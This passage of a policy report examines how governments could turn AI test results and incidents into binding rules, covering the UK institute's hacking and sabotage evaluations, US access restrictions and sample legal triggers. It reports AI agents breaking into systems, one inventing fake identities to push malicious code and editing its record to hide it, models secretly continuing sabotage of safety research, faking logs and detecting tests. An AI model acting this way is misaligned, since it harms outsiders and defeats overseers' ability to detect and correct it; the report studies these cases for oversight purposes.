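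Governments can legally share incident information with other countries, but within limits. California's annual report will contain only anonymised totals, according to Mayer Brown, so a foreign regulator could learn from it that something had happened but not which model to examine. Arnold and Llerena point out that some American state laws also restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal use. The EU's AI Act is more promising because it allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Canada or Japan could seek such an agreement without first passing its own reporting law. It would receive only what companies had told the EU, so an escaped agent that did no damage might still go unreported to either government.

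## Capability tests as evidence: who runs them and who gets access

A government that can expect only one incident report every few years needs another source of evidence. An institute can run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, before anyone gets hurt. But it needs access to the model, and most of the best models belong to American companies, which may decline to share them or may be ordered not to, as happened in June 2026.

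### From a test score to a legal duty

For a test result to trigger legal requirements, a government has to choose a dangerous ability to test for, decide what score is too high, say in advance what the law will require if a model reaches that score, and run the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has suitable tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. A British law could use it like this:

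- **Ability:** taking over a company's network without human help.
- **Level:** finishing all 32 steps in at least three of ten attempts.
- **Test:** ten attempts at AISI before release, with a fixed computing budget.
- **Consequence:** the developer may not release the model in Britain until AISI has approved its safeguards.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached that level in April 2026, but the result had no legal effect. Britain had chosen which ability to test and built the test, but it had not said what score would be too high or what would happen if a model reached it. AISI used the result to remind organisations to update their software, control access and keep logs.

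The other governments also have not tied legal consequences to a specific test result. Singapore advises companies on how to test agents. Brazil's bill would require tests of high-risk systems but does not say what result would block a release. South Korea imposes duties, but which models they cover depends on training compute. Australia plans compulsory independent evaluation with penalties, but by early December it had not said what would count as failing.

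American companies also disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses OpenAI's June proposal for a US federal law that would make evaluation before release compulsory. The government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails evaluation. Khan also points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. A legislator could therefore set a failing score for hacking today, but would struggle to set one for alignment.

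### Seven institutes compared

Seven of the eight countries have an AI safety or security institute, or a body that does similar work. A dash in the table means there is no comparable figure.

| Country | Size or funding | Legal power to obtain a model | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 100 technical specialists | None yet; a clause in the cyber bill would let the government inspect and test | Talks with the developer and advice to ministers |
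| Japan | Growing towards 200 staff | None, though businesses must cooperate with government measures | Guidance and publicity |
| South Korea | – | None of its own; the science ministry receives safety results for models that meet the law's conditions | An order to correct a breach, then a small fine |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | None yet; the government plans compulsory evaluation | Advice on changing the law |
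| Canada | C$50 million promised in June 2026 | None | Advice |
| Singapore | – | None | New testing advice |
| India | – | None | Risk frameworks for sectors such as telecoms and power |

The British institute (AISI) appears to be the only one of the seven that regularly tests American frontier models before release and publishes scores for them by name. Singapore's officials have described real cases of agents exceeding their authority, which are useful but don't show much about how often a particular model does so. The other six can read AISI's results, but AISI chooses its tests for British purposes. A Canadian ministry that wanted to know whether a model deceives its users in French would have to run its own tests.

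Access to models before release probably matters more than staff numbers. Without it, two hundred experts in Tokyo can study a model only after the developer has released it to the public.

### What the British tests found

In the April test, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected company.

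The April scores were out of date within a month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, still under that name, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. If a law had classed models as unsafe once they finished The Last Ones in five of ten attempts, Mythos Preview would have passed in April and failed in May.

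AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can do, counted in the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the difference is large:

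- doubling every 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer;
- doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The test was also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. Only six of its tasks took eight hours or more, the longest took twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A government that set its threshold at a full day's work could not have used this test to tell whether a model had reached it.

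AISI also tests safeguards. In June it was looking for ways around the protections on Fable 5, the general-use version of Anthropic's newest model. The head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, said it had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to the technology news site The Stack. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. At the end of the month, Anthropic said nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

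### The test that became an incident

The test most clearly linked to British policy went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in July the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

Nineteen unsanctioned actions followed, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed only three days after the behaviour began, when its security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. It then contained the incident in about an hour.

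AISI found several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable by the intended route. In others, the agent had what it needed and still went outside the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, separate from the speech at Imperial College that day, Narayan warned of the growing risk of agents that act beyond their instructions, a description that fits this case well. The Commons committee that reported in November was also thinking of how agents behaved in tests. Ministers do not seem to have cited the scores from The Last Ones, or the doubling times, as a reason for the clause on AI companies. The July test apparently strengthened the argument for a law more than those figures did, because it had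 nearly harmed somebody.

India's central bank came closer to acting on a capability alone with its June order to banks, but it used powers it already had.

### The American order of June 2026

A test finding did lead quickly to a binding measure in the United States, and that measure cut foreign testers off from the model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic by letter on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched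 off both models for everyone.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after ordinary foreign users had gone 19 days without it. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips for China, but had never used one so broadly.

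The government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government then lifted the order. Anthropic has an interest in describing the finding as minor, but if it is right, the government cut off every user in the world over something other models could already do.

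Officials had a signal, somebody to decide and a severe consequence, but no published threshold for acting. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A foreign regulator could adopt the standard too, though the companies would have written it.

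Anthropic mentions no exception for allied governments in its account. AISI had been testing Fable 5 only days earlier and presumably had to stop. It was testing Mythos 5 again by late July, so the interruption was short, but it came in the weeks just after release, when warnings are most useful. Australia's or Japan's institute would have had even less to work with, since neither had Britain's record of early access.

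Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

### Access by permission

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

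On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the companies not to share these models with Britain until American officials had tested them. An unnamed official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had lost early access, as it had in June, even though it had not passed an AI law.

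TNW quotes two critics who drew different lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected the US government to guard its lead more closely and thought that a British strategy could not rely on AISI for more than two years.

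Newton-Rex's remedy would work if a company simply preferred not to share its model, but it would do much less if the American government had ordered the company not to. A company facing a British duty to hand over a model and an American ban on doing so would probably obey the Americans and delay its British release. Europe's experience suggests that having a large market doesn't solve this either. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks before it could begin testing Mythos 5, and by then Mythos 5.1 was already out.

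Singapore's government has more or less accepted limited access to frontier models. In July Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how it would secure access to these models and how far behind the frontier would be acceptable. MDDI (2026) answered that most users do not need the very best models, that Singapore should "be realistic", and that it would work with several providers. It did not say how far behind was too far. Working with several providers makes sense for a hospital that needs a model to summarise notes, but it does little for testers, who need to examine the particular model that may be dangerous.

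The American government will probably see the evidence first. Anthropic has promised it early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Washington finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. Without the framework, an ally told that a model had passed would not have known which tests were used.

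### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two companies let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

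| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | No veto by the company | Independent, but the company may ask for delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

METR has more freedom at Anthropic, while OpenAI's arrangement brings in more points of view. Unlike a bank, either company can end its examination by letting a contract lapse.

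Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR looked for signs that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. AISI's pre-release tests largely miss this internal use. METR also told readers whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. This helps foreign officials, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or the main finding.

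If an assessor at OpenAI found that an unreleased model had been deleting records of its own mistakes, OpenAI would learn of it first. The Australian government would learn of it when the assessor published, perhaps after a delay that OpenAI had requested, and would get the version that OpenAI had redacted. The announced terms give Australia no right to read the logs, question the assessor or ask for another test. This is still better than in the summer, when the government waited months to learn that an agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal.

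A government could ask for more as a condition of doing business. Australia's planned law will require independent evaluation, and the government could accept an embedded assessor's work to meet this requirement if the assessor also sent it an unredacted copy.

### Ability and alignment

A hacking test measures what a model can do. Alignment is harder to test because it depends on what the model does when it has the choice, and the model may detect the test.

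In April AISI put four models into 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside an AI company, to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of them started any sabotage. When AISI gave them work in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning discussed the sabotage while its visible work looked innocent.

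Even hundreds of test scenarios can miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotaged one task in a thousand at random, a test of 297 tasks would have about a 74 per cent chance (0.999^297) of finding no sabotage. A company that gave the same model a million such tasks would see about a thousand cases.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. AISI found that every model could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. The Institute for Security + Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown, where an accurate result matters most. An earlier AISI study warned that a sophisticated model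 might sabotage its work only when confident of success.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had attacked a real project in AISI's July test. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas". The researchers recreated the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

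With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it attacked anyway when it returned to the task. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would hurt real people, so an institute that had only questioned these models would have been wrongly reassured.

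The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but they suspected this was partly because it thought someone might be testing its alignment. In both cases, the testers got less evidence from the newer model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 had given the same excuse in July for bad behaviour in a situation that involved real people.

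Another weak point is that developers usually set their own danger levels and write the argument that a model falls below them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research, and published both the original review and an updated version. Publishing the review lets outsiders check the reasoning. But as Khan says of the audits in OpenAI's proposal, checking whether a company has followed its own rules doesn't establish whether those rules are good enough.

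Passing a test also doesn't show that the next model would pass. AISI saw no unprompted sabotage by Mythos Preview in April, but in a different test in July, Mythos 5 invented people to trick a stranger. The tests looked for different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a minister who assumed the first result applied to Anthropic's models in general would have been badly misled.

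### Why an imperfect test is still worth having

Despite these faults, a test can reveal a danger before it causes harm. In April AISI was able to report that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network. The government would have learned this from incident reports only after somebody had lost a network, noticed that an AI system was responsible and told the authorities.

The faults also affect passes more than failures. A model that passes may be safe, may have recognised the test, or may have had ten lucky runs, whereas a model that fails has shown that it can do the dangerous thing, at least in those conditions. A law could therefore let a failed test add duties but never let a passed test remove them. If a developer must report incidents whatever its model's scores, it gains nothing when the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

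That works only where some basic duties already exist. Most of the eight countries have none, so if a model hides its behaviour, its developer has no duties.

A failed test can also mislead. In the June case, a government took drastic action over an ability that, according to Anthropic, older models shared. Before a government acts, an institute could run the same test on models already in use to show whether the new one adds to the danger. AISI already publishes such comparisons for hacking. It could do the same for alignment, although a comparison would be hard to interpret if one model detects that it is being tested and the other doesn't.

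## The time from warning to binding rule, and ways to shorten it

An institute that finds a danger in a model can warn ministers the same day, but companies do not have to change anything until a rule is in force, which can take years. The process has up to six stages: an event occurs, somebody detects it, officials accept that it calls for a law, they draft one, parliament passes it, and it enters into force.

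### Where the time goes

The table gives dates for the main measures in the eight countries. A dash marks a stage that has not happened or has no clear date.

| Measure | Event or warning | Officials accept the need | Text before parliament | Passed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, general AI law | – | June 2026 | – | – | – |
| UK, frontier AI law | February 2024, DSIT calls developers' duties unclear | July 2024, Labour wins on a promise to legislate | October 2026, one clause in the cyber bill | – | – |
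| Singapore, election deepfakes | Deepfakes in foreign elections | By September 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 15 October 2024 | 22 January 2025 |
| Brazil, general AI law | – | – | 2023 | Senate only, 10 December 2024 | – |
| Brazil, children online | 6 August 2025, Felca's video | August 2025 | 2022 | August 2025 | 17 March 2026 |
| Canada, AIDA | – | By June 2022 | June 2022 | Lapsed, January 2025 | – |
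| Canada, chatbot rules | 10 February 2026, Tumbler Ridge | By June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | – | – |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | – | – | By late 2024 | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | – | – | 2025 | 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Australia, frontier AI law | 19 June 2026, Medicare break-in | July 2026, before officials knew of the break-in | – | – | – |

The countries lose time at different stages. British ministers accepted the case for a law in 2024 but took more than two years to put even one clause before Parliament. Brazil and Canada wrote their general bills fairly early but could not pass them. South Korea passed its Act, waited 13 months for it to take effect, and suspended the fines for at least another year.

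The Medicare break-in is the best case for studying the early stages, because most of its dates are public. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the Australian government. The prime minister announced a regulator 61 days after that. More than half of those 144 days had passed before any official in Australia could have acted, so a faster parliament would not have shortened that part of the delay.

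### Thirty months of AI progress

An attempt to pass a general AI law can realistically last 30 months. AIDA was in the Canadian Parliament for about 31 months without passing, and Labour has governed Britain for 29 months without introducing the AI bill it promised.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a sense of how much AI can change in thirty months. The company estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed, without help, 23 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. By October, seven months later, the figure was 46 per cent. Thirty months is about four times as long. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same seven months.

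The subject of a law can change several times between the first draft and the first fine. A legislator who assumed in March that agents fail at about three-quarters of two-to-four-hour research tasks would have had to revise that to just over half by October. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A law that took 30 months from December 2026 would arrive in June 2029, 15 months after OpenAI's target.

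The figure cannot double four more times, because it is a percentage that starts at 46. If the odds of success rose by the same factor in each interval, agents would complete about 98 per cent of these tasks after four intervals. The measure would then barely change, even if agents learned to do other things. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise since March may come from staff learning which tasks to hand over.

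The figures matter for safety mainly because faster research could bring the next models sooner. They don't measure danger, since an agent that finishes more research tasks is not necessarily more likely to deceive anyone. There is some evidence of faster model development at another company, Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had not run a controlled experiment.

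A law that takes a long time to pass can still be useful if its requirements stay relevant as models change. A duty to report when an AI agent breaks into a computer system makes as much sense for the models of 2029 as for those of 2026, but a pass mark on a hacking test could be out of date before legislators vote on it.

### Grok in January 2026

Governments can move much faster than this. By late December 2025, many users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, including some of children. By 2 January, French ministers had reported the content to prosecutors and an Indian member of parliament had complained to the IT ministry, so the table measures time from that day. It includes Indonesia and Malaysia, the first two countries to block Grok.

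| Country | First step | Days from 2 January |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocks Grok, 10 January | 8 |
| Malaysia | Suspends access to Grok, 11 January | 9 |
| United Kingdom | Opens a formal investigation and announces that a new offence will take effect, 12 January | 10 |
| India | Tightens its rules on AI-generated content, February | 30 to 57 |
| Japan | Asks X to make improvements, 9 January | 7, but not binding |
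| Brazil | A children's safety law takes effect, 17 March | 74, but not a response to Grok |

The table's entries for India, Brazil and Britain need qualification. India's government had already promised deepfake rules in October 2025, so Grok was at most one reason for them, and the ministry may have used its older powers against X sooner. Brazil's first binding step against Grok is harder to date, and its Congress had passed the law listed in the table the year before. Britain's investigation did not itself require X to change anything.

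The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. People had been using Grok to undress women in pictures since at least May 2025. Indonesia took about eight months to respond, counting from that month.

None of the binding steps in the table needed a new act of parliament. Britain's new offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent was already in a 2025 act, and ministers only had to bring it into force. X's duties were also fairly clear. The law firm Katten's briefing *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network like any other user's post. Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, could therefore investigate X without waiting for ministers to decide how to regulate AI.

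Outsiders could also easily measure the harm without access to the company's records. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from the last week of December and New Year's Day. It found that 53 per cent contained people in "minimal attire", most of them women. By contrast, Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only when OpenAI chose to disclose it. Grok's victims could also recognise themselves, complain and sue.

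Warnings about frontier models have few of these advantages. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers from the acceleration of AI research and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Three months later none of the eight countries had passed such rules. There was no victim for a minister to meet, and no existing offence covered the danger. The companies held most of the evidence, and experts disagreed about how serious the danger was.

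Blocking one app is also far easier than regulating an industry, which partly explains the gap between eight days and 30 months. And the quick measures had limited effect. Malaysia restored access after 12 days and Indonesia after 22, but people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June. By 3 February Ofcom was publicly explaining the limits of its powers over chatbots. The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography.

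Singapore introduced no new mandate in response to the Grok episode. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) pointed to its existing online safety codes and to a coming act that would give victims of online harm some relief. The episode was misuse, since Grok's users mostly got what they had asked for, so the speed of the response is weak evidence of how governments would handle an alignment failure. If an agent hid its mistakes from a hospital, for example, there might be no complaint to start any of these procedures.

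### The dispute over waiting

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that "highly committal" measures should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. A ban or a licensing system can be hard to reverse, and it may protect nobody if officials have misunderstood the risk. The paper also calls for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or a textbook.

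Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* quotes a call for a "blueprint" that would match policy responses to possible future conditions, such as a dangerous capability or a proven harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence can also prolong the lack of it. The paper describes the existing evidence as biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much harder to measure than others. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A government that wanted evidence about why chatbots become hostile would have lacked an explanation of the best case available.

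A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers had taken some comfort from that record. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more AI evidence with the tobacco industry's campaigns to delay regulation. They note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas researchers still disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

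Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by barring the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, document risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and cost much less if they turn out to be unnecessary.

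They listed 15 such measures and checked which ones seven governments had adopted by February 2025. The UK and Canada each had one, a safety institute. South Korea, which had passed its Act two months earlier, had three in full and five in part. Brazil had proposed six, at least in part, and enacted none. These governments were waiting for evidence but had not fully adopted most of the measures that would have produced it.

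California has since tried something close to this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and reporting. The law's definitions turned out not to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Mistakes in process rules do less harm than mistakes in bans, but a badly drafted process rule can still fail to produce the intended evidence.

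An early law could also be too rigid. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written while the British government was drafting an AI bill, advised ministers not to rush. It recommended that Parliament leave technical details such as thresholds and test methods to expert bodies, which could revise them as the technology changed.

Delegation is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody will revise the rules. South Korea's government can change its computing threshold by decree, but by early December it had not done so. Delay can also make a plan obsolete. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute thought the cyber risks from frontier models were too limited to justify strict rules yet. Nineteen months later, Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network, and Britain still had no AI bill.

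### If-then commitments and the size of the safety margin

The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues wanted resembles an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay until they are ready. In its main example, the capability might be giving someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no real expertise, more than a 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer would then have to stop users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model.

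People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can accept this, because it offers protection if the model arrives next year and requires little more than some testing if it never does. Drafting also happens before the model arrives, so it doesn't add to the delay afterward.

Carnegie Endowment recommends a safety margin, so that the safeguards apply when a model comes near the dangerous level rather than when it reaches it. The longer a government takes to act, the larger this margin has to be. Suppose it wants a rule in force by the time models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of such tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the government would need to start at this level:

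starting level = 8 hours ÷ 2^(delay in months ÷ 4.7)

| Time from finding to rule | Growth in task length meanwhile | Level at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | About 7 hours |
| 9 months | 3.8 times | About 2 hours |
| 30 months | 83 times | About 6 minutes |

A two-hour threshold is early but still informative to officials, whereas a six-minute threshold would cover many harmless models, and people would reasonably ask why it should lead to a law. A government that needs 30 months therefore can't make up for the delay by lowering the threshold. The real trend may be faster or slower than assumed here, but a modest change in the doubling time would not alter that conclusion.

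If-then commitments have other limits. They suit dangers that arrive in one large step better than those that build up through many small incidents, such as agents falsifying minor records. They depend on reliable tests, which hardly exist for alignment. Developers may also include a clause that releases them if a less careful competitor gets ahead.

A condition that nobody has to obey is also easy to explain away once it has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a commitment someone might have made in 2020 to pause development if an AI system deceived people or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things in tests, and development has continued. One can read this as a broken promise, or as a sign that the condition was too broad, because it would have stopped the whole industry over behaviour that had hurt nobody.

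### Standby powers, review dates and shared triggers

A standby power can cut the time between a finding and a rule to weeks, because parliament has already approved the power. Britain's response to Grok came close to this, since it relied on an offence that lawmakers had approved before the scandal. The Tony Blair Institute mentioned interim powers for ministers as one option for frontier AI while a permanent regulator was still under discussion.

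Parliament gives up some control when it approves such a power, because it doesn't know what danger ministers will use it against. If the power is vague, a minister could use it to punish an unpopular company. Lawmakers can limit this risk by making each use expire after a few months unless they vote to extend it. A minister might also never use the power, for fear of losing access to the best models. To address this, lawmakers could require ministers to publish a reason whenever the safety institute asks them to act and they refuse.

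Review clauses with fixed dates address the delay that occurs when nothing dramatic happens and nobody gets round to deciding. The Australian Productivity Commission's plan to review existing law before imposing the guardrails, for example, could have been a reasonable sequence if it had included a deadline.

If dangers arise at random times, the average wait for a review is half the interval between reviews. If it then takes three months to act, the average delay is nine months with annual reviews and six months with reviews every six months. But frequent reviews take up officials' time and give lobbyists a regular chance to weaken a rule. A government that opposes change can also let a review date pass if the old threshold stays in place by default. Requiring ministers to publish a decision and their reasons by that date at least makes it possible to hold them to account.

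Governments could also agree on a shared trigger for action. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that the most powerful states promise in advance to act if anyone finds certain dangerous capabilities, and then check each other's compliance. One objection is that this lets everyone keep advancing until they are close to those capabilities and hope to stop in time. A treaty would also need the United States and China to join, and middle powers can't make them do so.

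Eight middle powers could make a smaller agreement, under which a confirmed finding by one country's institute would start the same temporary duties in all of them. Canada would no longer need its own early access to a model that the British had tested. Developers would also find it harder to stay out of eight markets, including India's, than out of Singapore's alone. However, the other countries would have to trust a test they had not run, and a mistaken finding would trigger duties in all eight. If Washington again asked companies to withhold a model from the British, all eight would lose the warning.

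### A sample trigger

The following hypothetical trigger combines several of these ideas. It covers AI agents that break into computers on their own initiative.

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Signal | An AI agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission, and no person told it to |
| Threshold | Two confirmed cases within 90 days by agents that share a base model, or one confirmed case in which the agent also hid or falsified records of what it did |
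| Decider | A panel from the safety institute, the cyber security agency and the courts, which must publish its finding within 21 days of the report that could complete the threshold |
| Consequence | For 180 days, companies that offer agents built on that model must keep logs the agents can't change, monitor their outside connections and show the institute the logs; the duties then lapse unless parliament extends them |

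The law would also need one permanent duty, to report a suspected case within 72 hours of discovering it. Without that duty, the panel would depend on whatever developers chose to disclose. The temporary duties would start automatically when the panel found that the threshold had been met, so no minister would have to take the political risk of imposing them.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. Under this rule it would have reported the case by 15 August, and the panel would have ruled by 5 September, five days before OpenAI actually sent its email. That case alone might not have met the threshold. But OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May, and the two cases together would have met it if both groups of agents shared a base model and the panel learned of both cases. The Hugging Face break-in could have met the threshold by itself, because the agents there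 faked parts of their logs.

A report might be mistaken, for example because an agent used a login that its owner had approved and forgotten about. Suppose a harmless model attracts five mistaken reports in 90 days, and the panel wrongly confirms one in ten. If one confirmed case were enough, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Requiring two would reduce it to about 8 per cent, assuming the panel's mistakes are independent. But if all five reports arise from the same forgotten login, the panel could make the same mistake five times, and requiring a second confirmation would give little extra protection. A false alarm would require companies to do six months of extra logging and monitoring, which is tolerable for a large developer but could be hard on a start-up that only built its product on the model.

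A developer could try to evade the rule by giving each version of a model a new name, so the rule counts cases by base model. It could also instruct agents to "use any means necessary" and then argue that it had authorised everything, so the rule depends on whether the system's owner gave permission and whether a person ordered that particular entry. The easiest way to evade the rule would be to never search its own records, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer discovers a case. The panel should therefore accept reports from victims and researchers. The law might also have to require a minimum amount of monitoring before any case occurs, which would make the rule more expensive.

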